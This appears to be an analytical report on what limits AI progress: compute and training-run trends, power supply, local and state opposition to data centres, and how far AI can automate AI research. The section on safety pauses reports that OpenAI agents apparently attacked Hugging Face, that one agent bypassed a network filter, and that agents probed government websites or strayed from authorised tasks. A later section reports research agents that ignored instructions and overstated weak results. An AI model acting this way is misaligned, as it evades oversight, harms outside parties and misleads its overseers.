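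Epoch AI gave three reasons why the trends might break. Investors might lose confidence, or governments might regulate tightly. Chips or energy might run short. AI systems might also take over much of the research that improves AI, which could speed progress up. Epoch AI considered investment the largest uncertainty.

The report pays less attention to the share of the world's compute that one run would take. In 2025 the largest runs used about 2.5% of installed AI computing capacity, which was growing about 2.3-fold a year. If runs grow fourfold a year without getting longer, one run would take about 40% of the world's capacity after five years. If runs also lengthen by 20% a year, the share would be about 16%. The 2024 analysis estimated that a single developer could devote between 16% and 40% of the stock to its largest run, so the trend could continue for those five years, but not much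 longer. After that, a developer's largest run can grow only about as fast as the world's chip stock. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up production further would require dramatic economic changes.

Supply has so far kept up with the projections in the 2024 analysis. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would together draw 30 GW, as much power as Epoch AI had expected to be available for AI in the whole United States in 2030. Those chips are equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If the stock keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, it will reach about 560 million by the end of 2029, and a quarter of that, about 140 million, would exceed the 100 million in the median estimate.

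### Training runs since 2024

Training runs at first grew faster than the trend. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have been trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. Grok 4 followed in July with about 5e26 FLOP, ten times the largest runs of a year earlier. From that level, growth of about 3.3-fold a year would reach 2e29 FLOP by mid-2030.

In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although the trend of fourfold annual growth implied a run of about 2e27 FLOP by then. Runs may have stopped growing, or developers may have stopped publishing enough for outsiders to measure them. The estimates are too rough to show which. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, ranges from 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP, a fourfold difference equal to a full year of growth on the trend.

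Developers may also choose a smaller run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Earlier GPT generations used roughly a hundred times as much compute as their predecessors, and on that pattern GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 1e27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI instead used a smaller model than GPT-4.5 and, according to Epoch AI, put its effort into post-training, the stages after pre-training that include reinforcement learning. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI had already completed the larger run for GPT-4.5, so a hard limit on power or chips probably doesn't explain the choice. But the case weakens the assumption that developers will always want the largest run they can afford. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute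 than GPT-5 did.

### The Capabilities Index

If bottlenecks were slowing AI, the models themselves should be improving more slowly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one way to check. It combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, so that it can compare models released years apart even after the older tests have become too easy. In its basic form, a model with index value C is expected to score

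1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

on a benchmark of difficulty d, where a measures how sharply that benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, points out that the method uses no information about time or compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents it as a way to detect sudden accelerations, and it should also reveal a slowdown.

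According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that month, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 two years later. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page lists a best score of 173, but a change to its statistical method in November 2026 may account for some of the increase.

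A steady trend is good evidence that no shortage had seriously held back the best models by autumn 2026, once developers' workarounds are taken into account. It is weaker evidence that compute was plentiful. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so this new method accounts for much of the pace, and it may have made up for slower growth in pre-training. If Ord is right that reinforcement learning could expand without much extra compute only because it started with so little, that help will run out.

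A modest slowdown would also take time to show up in the index. If half of the 14 points came from fourfold annual growth in compute, and points rise with the logarithm of compute, then a fall to twofold growth would reduce progress to 10.5 points a year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini is five points wide, so the change would take about a year to stand out from the noise. Models depend on data centres that companies began planning a year or more earlier, so a construction delay would affect the index late.

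The single number can hide a shortage that affects only some skills. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index in September 2026 but 164 on the software engineering version, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A high score also does not guarantee that a model can do a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

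## The view that government and company decisions set the pace

Two of the breaks in trend that Epoch AI thought most credible in 2025, a loss of investor confidence and tight regulation, would come from decisions rather than shortages. The argument for this view is that a developer with enough money can usually get round a slow grid or a shortage of chips, but would find it much harder to get round a county's refusal of a building permit. Rules on chip exports and visas, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, are decisions of the same kind. In terms of the Leontief formula, permission is one more input that no amount of the others can replace. It can also be lost in a day, whereas a shortage of memory or transformers usually builds up over months.

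### Local refusals

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, tracks disputes over data centres across the United States. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in three months. Heatmap Pro, the data service of a climate news site, counts only projects that developers cancelled after sustained opposition. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives Heatmap Pro's total for the first nine months of the year. The table adds earlier and later figures from PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026), Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

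| Period | What the count covers | Planned investment | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | about $156 billion | PYMNTS |
| January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | about $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | $68 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| January–June 2026 | Cancelled | about $130 billion | Random Lengths News |
| July–September 2026 | Cancelled | about $130 billion | Random Lengths News |
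| July–September 2026 | Halted | $64 billion | McLaren |

These counts are rough. The two estimates for the third quarter differ by a factor of two. Data Center Watch's total halved in the spring, while Heatmap Pro's cancellations sped up in the summer. Both could be right, since a project that opponents delay in one quarter may be cancelled in a later one. Random Lengths News reports that only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so Heatmap Pro thinks its own total is too low. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes how governments have also begun to restrict data centres before anyone proposes one, which leaves no cancelled project to count.

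Heatmap Pro's $260 billion in cancelled projects is small next to what developers are building. At Abilene's price of about $32 billion for roughly a gigawatt, it would pay for about 8 GW, or more if the cancelled budgets left out the chips. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which draws on satellite images, estimates that American developers began building 8.4 GW of capacity between July and September alone and had 58 GW under construction in November. Some of the cancelled projects would never have opened anyway, because developers often apply in several places and build in one.

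American public opinion has moved quickly against data centres. In an August poll by Heatmap Pro and Embold Research, 75% of Americans said they would oppose one near their home, whereas a year earlier they were about evenly split. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. The elections for governor may matter more, because nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, and Cleanview estimates that those states hold 41% of the country's planned capacity.

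### New York and Texas

New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that stops state permits for new data centres above 50 MW for up to a year. State legislators had passed a broader bill in June, with permanent rules such as a requirement for 90% renewable electricity by 2040, but Hochul issued the narrower order first, according to BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026). In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a similar moratorium because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill.

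New York's order probably affects AI developers little. The state had not attracted the largest sites, according to AP's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Sid Jha, who runs the climate-risk company Arbol, told Higgins that data centres would move to states with friendlier rules (*In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*). His argument is good for a ban in one state but weaker for bans in nine, especially if Texas is one of them.

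The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* distinguishes two pauses in Texas that news coverage has often treated as one. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to join the state's grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, suspended its first group study of large power users the same day, and it stopped approving data centres of 75 MW or more to switch on. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT had already planned some audits, but Abbott changed the timetable and added requirements. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

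The permit halt lasted eight weeks. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, including one for a $24 billion SpaceX project. The grid pause was almost four months old by 28 November, and nobody had found a notice lifting it. ERCOT must report to the state's utility commission by 10 December, and the commissioners plan to discuss the findings on 17 December. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium of her own.

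The Texas queue overstates how much capacity is at stake. In August it held more than 1,800 requests for a total of 474 GW, about five times the highest demand the state's grid has ever met. In September, ERCOT left 373 projects totaling 302 GW out of its first study and placed 204 projects with 66 GW in the top tier. Even 66 GW is more than the total under construction nationwide.

Texan developers kept building during the pauses. In October, while both were in force, Crusoe began a 450 MW building for Microsoft at Abilene. A four-month pause in grid connections may not delay a building that takes 18 months to finish, since it does not need the grid when work starts, but it delays a finished data centre with no power source of its own by a day for each day the pause lasts.

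### Where the 50 to 60% estimate comes from

Goldman Sachs forecast in May 2026 that only 50 to 60% of planned American data centre capacity would open on time. The figure soon appeared in discussions of local opposition. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) cites it in the caption to a photograph of a lawn sign against a data centre. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, by contrast, told Arshad that she expected 50 to 60% of projects to be late.

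Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) bases its estimate on construction schedules from Aterio, a data provider, and on how earlier schedules had turned out. About 72% of the data centres due within the next four quarters had opened on time, and a smaller share of those due later had. After allowing for current risks, the analysts estimated that about 60% would open on time over the coming year and 50% over the coming two. They named supply-chain and labour shortages as the most common causes of delay, and mentioned developers who file several applications for one project. They did not mention opposition, so none of the shortfall in their estimate can be attributed to it.

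The historical rate gives a rough upper limit on how much of the shortfall opposition could explain. If 28% of projects were already late, only about 12 of the 40 percentage points missing in the coming year are new, and anything else that has got worse would account for part of those 12. The limit is rough because the 72% is a share of data centres and the 60% a share of capacity, and because some of the older projects also met opposition.

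In October Goldman did consider opposition directly, and concluded that its near-term effect had been limited. According to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* (2026), the bank raised its forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 by 5 GW, to 64 GW, and cut its forecast for the end of 2027 by 5 GW, to 90 GW. Goldman described the outlook as largely unchanged, which is fair for the 2027 total, but the growth it expects during 2027 fell from 36 GW to 26 GW. Part of that drop may be due to projects that will now open sooner.

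Another forecaster, Sightline Climate, expected in February that 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 would open late or never. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that it blamed power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 GW of that capacity showed no sign of construction at the time, so most of it was going to miss 2026 regardless of what voters did later in the year.

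### Pauses on safety grounds

AI developers also stopped some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI's pauses followed a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

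| What stopped | When | How long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by 18 August | At least ten days | Restarted 28 August |
| Anthropic: its riskier training environments | Disclosed 31 August | Several weeks | Probably over |
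| OpenAI: other training, testing and tool-using inference for its most capable models | By 25 September | No fixed end | Apparently still in force in early October |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Reported 28 September | No fixed end | Shelved |

Accounts differ on why OpenAI paused training in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the pause to an agent that got past a network filter during a training run on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press tied it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI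 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower AI development. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and said he agreed about pacing. Neither promise commits a company to train less, so the essay has not by itself caused a measurable delay.

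During these pauses, OpenAI had the chips and electricity to continue the work it had stopped. Its own judgement was the binding constraint on that work for those weeks, although it could presumably use the chips for other models and experiments.

### How much time the decisions have cost

Sceptics can reply that most of these delays lasted weeks and affected a few projects, and the figures so far support them. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, a two-week delay to its whole schedule leaves it with about 5% less at any given time than it would have had. Construction starts fell by 28% in the third quarter, but they were still 55% higher than a year before, and October was the second-biggest month on record.

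The reply is less convincing about the future. Opposition mostly stops projects before construction begins, and Goldman Sachs estimates that construction usually takes 18 to 24 months after permits. A data centre that a town refused in autumn 2026 would therefore have opened in 2028, so the refusal does not affect today's capacity. OpenAI's September pause was also broader than the one in August and had no end date, though two cases are too few to show a trend.

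Many refusals are a reaction to physical shortage, which is a harder problem for the permission view. Hochul and Abbott both cited the strain on the grid and the cost to households. Arshad describes research from Cornell University which found that data centres on four American grids paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025. If developers paid the full cost and brought their own power, some opponents would probably drop their objections. Others object to noise, water use or AI itself, and more power plants would not satisfy them.

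Telling the two apart would require following individual projects from first application to opening. The record would need each project's capacity in gigawatts and the dates on which its developer applied for permits, ordered equipment, secured power, started building and switched on. It would also need the reason for each delay and whether a refused project reappeared elsewhere. Decisions will have set the pace if the capacity missing in 2028 belongs mainly to projects that had chips and power lined up but no permit, and their developers found no other site. They will not have set it if most of that capacity was waiting for transformers or turbines, or opened a few months later in another state. For the safety pauses, the record would need to show how many chips stood idle, for how long, and which releases were delayed as a result. Companies have published the dates of some pauses, but the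 effect on their schedules is much harder to see from outside.

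## The view that AI can do the work of scarce researchers

Better software can make up for missing chips. With a method that trains a model using a third of the compute, a developer with 100,000 chips can do what used to take 300,000. People who can find such methods are scarce, but AI systems may come to do much of their work, and a developer could then do more research by running more copies of a model. Better algorithms would make the next model more capable and let each copy run on less compute, which would speed up the search for still better algorithms. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In its strongest form, a software-only intelligence explosion, algorithms improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

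Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, argues that AI has begun to help build better AI. It cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Anthropic also asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed by April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

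The main objection is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. No one knows whether a new training method works until someone has trained a model with it. If a company had 100 times as many researchers and the same chips, each would have a hundredth of the compute for testing ideas. AI systems that do research also need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

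Defenders of the idea reply that extra research labour can save compute. Researchers can test ideas on small models, design experiments more carefully and drop weak ideas sooner. The amount saved depends on how easily research labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

### Elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, describes how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will increase its compute per researcher by σ%. In the standard formula, with compute K and labour L equally weighted, research output is

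Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches zero, this becomes the Leontief formula, in which the scarcer input alone sets output. At σ = 1 it becomes Y = √(K × L).

Suppose K and L both start at 1, so that output is 1, and then AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. At σ = 1, output is √100, or 10. At σ = 2, ρ is ½ and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. The table gives output for other amounts of labour.

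| Elasticity (σ) | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Below an elasticity of 1, output has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. At 0.5, compute is the binding constraint for a company with 100 times the labour, which could nearly double its output again by doubling its chips. At 2, doubling the chips would add only about 8%. But an elasticity just below 1 still leaves room for large gains in practice. At 0.8, 100 times the labour produces more than five times the output, which would be a dramatic acceleration even though it eventually stops.

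### Estimates from company data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies bought. Between 2014 and 2024 compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using so much more compute per employee that its share of their budgets grew, compute was replacing labour. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, of pay, headcount, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

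Their first model measures compute in FLOP and gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to pay leads a company to use about 380 times as much compute per employee. The second model counts experiments close to the size of the company's best model, which need more FLOP every year as the best model grows. Although each FLOP got cheaper, the price of one such experiment rose faster than pay, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. That suggests they couldn't replace experiments with people. The second model's estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that companies need experiments and staff in fixed proportions.

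The two results therefore differ because they address different questions about research. If small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models, the first is closer to the truth, and a compute shortage would not necessarily stop a software explosion. If researchers have to test ideas near full scale, the second is closer.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of the compute used to train released models, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. By contrast, Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent several times more on experiments than on final runs. An error in the ratio would affect the elasticity only if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption also means that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments each year, and Whitfill and Wu warn that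 the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Much of the pay data comes from job adverts and salary websites.

The first estimate is also less stable than they suggest. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, when they changed how they priced compute. With only the years from 2020 onwards, it is 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

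An elasticity above 1 would not be enough for an explosion anyway, because new ideas may get harder to find. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on their current level A and on research effort F:

rate of improvement ∝ A^φ × F^λ

Here φ describes how past progress affects new discoveries, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. If σ is above 1, improvement becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, φ alone has to be greater than 1. But if φ were above 1, even a fixed team of human researchers would produce explosive progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

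Later work has looked at a different shortage, that of people. AI may be able to do some research tasks and not others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity when compute is unlimited but people must still do some of the tasks. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, capacity can rise by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ, which is below 1, is now the elasticity between research tasks. At σ = 0.5, capacity can rise fourfold if AI can do half the tasks and 100-fold if it can do 90%. If σ is close to zero, the limits are only twofold and tenfold. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the steps nobody has sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that human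 review has become the bottleneck.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were running agents for 3.1 working days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

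The same account contains some of the best evidence that compute is scarce even with this extra labour. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Chip use for other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other, perhaps less valuable, experiments waiting for the chips. OpenAI thinks compute may limit progress more as other bottlenecks shrink.

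Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes Anthropic's own index, published on 17 September. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

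To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The index measures who does the work, which is a poor guide to how much faster the work goes.

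Anthropic has been more cautious about speed. Its August 2026 Risk Report, described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), concluded that AI made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. This fits the index fairly well. If AI could do 26% of tasks in unlimited amounts, the formula above would allow research capacity to rise to about 1.8 times its level without AI at σ = 0.5. This ignores the help AI gives with other tasks and the time people spend supervising it.

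All these figures are self-reported by companies that sell the models they measured, and the underlying evidence can be thin. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February assessment that its models could not easily replace entry-level researchers and found that the assessment rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

Anthropic later gave METR internal data and access to staff for a review published on 5 November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. This finding and the August figure can both be right, because the August figure compares research with and without AI, while a comparison with the year before also includes the effect of extra chips and staff. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was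 speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much. Anthropic removed the details of what drove the speed-up from the published review, so outsiders can't separate the effect of AI from that of more compute.

### An outside test

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use, chips for experiments and web access, but could not find the answers online. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

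Both agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed much the same ideas as the human authors. They rejected those ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and wrote up the weak negative results as findings. Each gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. They also ignored instructions, including length limits.

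Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000, so more labour from the same agents would probably not have helped. They lacked the judgement to use the resources they already had. This suggests that experienced researchers will stay scarce for longer than programmers.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and got similar results. They plan to test newer models on more papers. Unlike benchmarks with a fixed score to improve, the method could show when the judgement gap closes.

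### Whether the loop sustains itself

Partial automation might still be enough to keep AI progress speeding up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, worked out what that would take. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with the same number of people and chips. That happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

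- the return to research, meaning the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of points gained for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. Past models suggest that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold, if better algorithms raise the index as much as extra compute does. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by more than about 15%.

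To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and his co-authors compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic staff later reported that it made them about four times as productive, or 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. The authors think even fourfold is very likely too high. Anthropic's August judgement implies a less than twofold gain, or at most about 4% a point.

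The 15% threshold is also uncertain. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for pre-training small models, to tenfold. At tenfold, with research inputs still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% figure would exceed it. At 2.5-fold, the estimate for pre-training at the largest scale, the threshold rises to about 18%. Because AI use at OpenAI is growing rapidly, research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold further.

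Their formulas also allow a check that does not rely on staff surveys. Older research implies that one more point on the index is worth as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of the AI. The effect on total research effort is that gain multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If the gain is 30%, the share would have to be about half to meet the 15% threshold. If the gain is 15%, a developer would have to spend practically its whole research budget on running AI researchers. No company publishes this share, but salaries and experiments probably still account for most of the spending.

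The balance could change because each further improvement in models seems to add more to research than the last, and because higher revenue can pay for more chips even if the software loop is too weak on its own. Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's compute to a tenth reduces the total by 45%, but even eliminating the step would reduce the total by only half. Cunningham and his co-authors expect this kind of uneven progress, since AI does best where it can easily check its answers.

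### An experiment to measure the elasticity

A company could measure the elasticity directly by randomly giving its research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then comparing how much each team improved its algorithms. Randomising matters because managers normally give the most chips to the teams they think are most promising. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest this experiment but note that it would be expensive. As cheaper versions, they suggest using AI agents in place of extra human researchers, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

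The table of outputs above shows why the survey would provide little information. With twice the labour, output rises by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish the two. Even OpenAI's 3.1 agent-days per human day would multiply output by only 1.6 to 2.3 across the same range, assuming that the agents were as good as its staff. With 100 times the labour, output would be multiplied by 2 at the lower elasticity and by 30 at the higher one. An experiment therefore needs very large differences in labour, which only AI agents can supply at a reasonable cost. But if the agents lack judgement, the experiment would measure how well extra engineering replaces compute and would miss the effect of better ideas.

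The experiment would also have to test whether small tests are good enough, which Whitfill and Wu's data could not settle. Some teams could be limited to small models while others ran tests near full scale, and the company would then try the best ideas from both groups in a large training run. If the ideas from small tests worked just as well in that run, extra researchers could replace much of the compute. If most of those ideas failed, the elasticity would be closer to zero, and more researchers would mainly lengthen the queue for chips.

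## Is electricity the first limit?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited". Epoch AI's 2024 analysis also identified power as the most likely limit on training runs. But a December 2025 essay by four of its researchers, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, collected in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

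Part of the disagreement comes from treating four shortages as one. A region may have too few power plants to meet its highest demand. It may have enough plants but too little capacity on the power lines between them and a new site. The site may be waiting for equipment, mainly transformers, which change voltage, and gas turbines, which burn gas to drive a generator. Or the plants may be short of fuel. A new power plant helps a region that has too few, but it doesn't help a site waiting for capacity on a crowded line, and the plant may face a similar wait.

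*Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), an article in the magazine Works in Progress, argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble delivering it. This is a little too optimistic about generation. PJM, the largest American grid, could not buy enough future capacity in 2025 to cover the demand it projected. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028.

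Some of this shortage, though, comes from delays in connecting new projects to the grid. PJM's electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion at auction in 2025 to secure enough power, up from $2.2 billion the year before. At the time, many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting five years or more to join the grid. According to the same article, the auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of those projects had been connected.

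### How much power data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, equal to a constant load of 55 gigawatts. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected about 950 TWh for 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. Its later World Energy Outlook 2026 put the figure at 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI-optimised sites account for about three-quarters of the increase.

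Either projection implies growth of about 15% a year, slightly below the 17% of 2025. Consumption at AI sites is growing much faster than at the rest, and rose 50% in 2025. The IEA also used satellite images to track 93 large AI sites that companies are building or expanding. Their combined capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, doubling about every seven months, and should reach about 50 GW when the sites are complete. The IEA inferred these figures, which measure how much power the sites could draw. Satellite images can show finished buildings and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are running.

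Data centres in general use much less electricity than their capacity would allow. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports IEA figures of 120 GW of capacity today and another 120 GW by 2030. The 485 TWh used in 2025 is less than half of what today's capacity could use in a year, though the true share is somewhat higher because some of that capacity opened after 2025. Operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first.

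| Forecast | Area | AI power | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | United States | at least 50 GW | 2028 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI (2025) | World | 100 GW | 2030 |
| Ostrovsky (2026) | United States | up to 100 GW | 2030 |
| IEA (2026) | World, added to today's capacity | about 90 GW | 2030 |

The figure in the last row is three-quarters of the IEA's additional 120 GW. Anthropic made its estimate while asking the US government to make building easier, so it had a reason to choose a high figure. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) is by EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, and includes a forecast by Epoch AI. Works in Progress quotes the report's world total. A year later, Ostrovsky thought the United States alone might reach that level if the trend continued.

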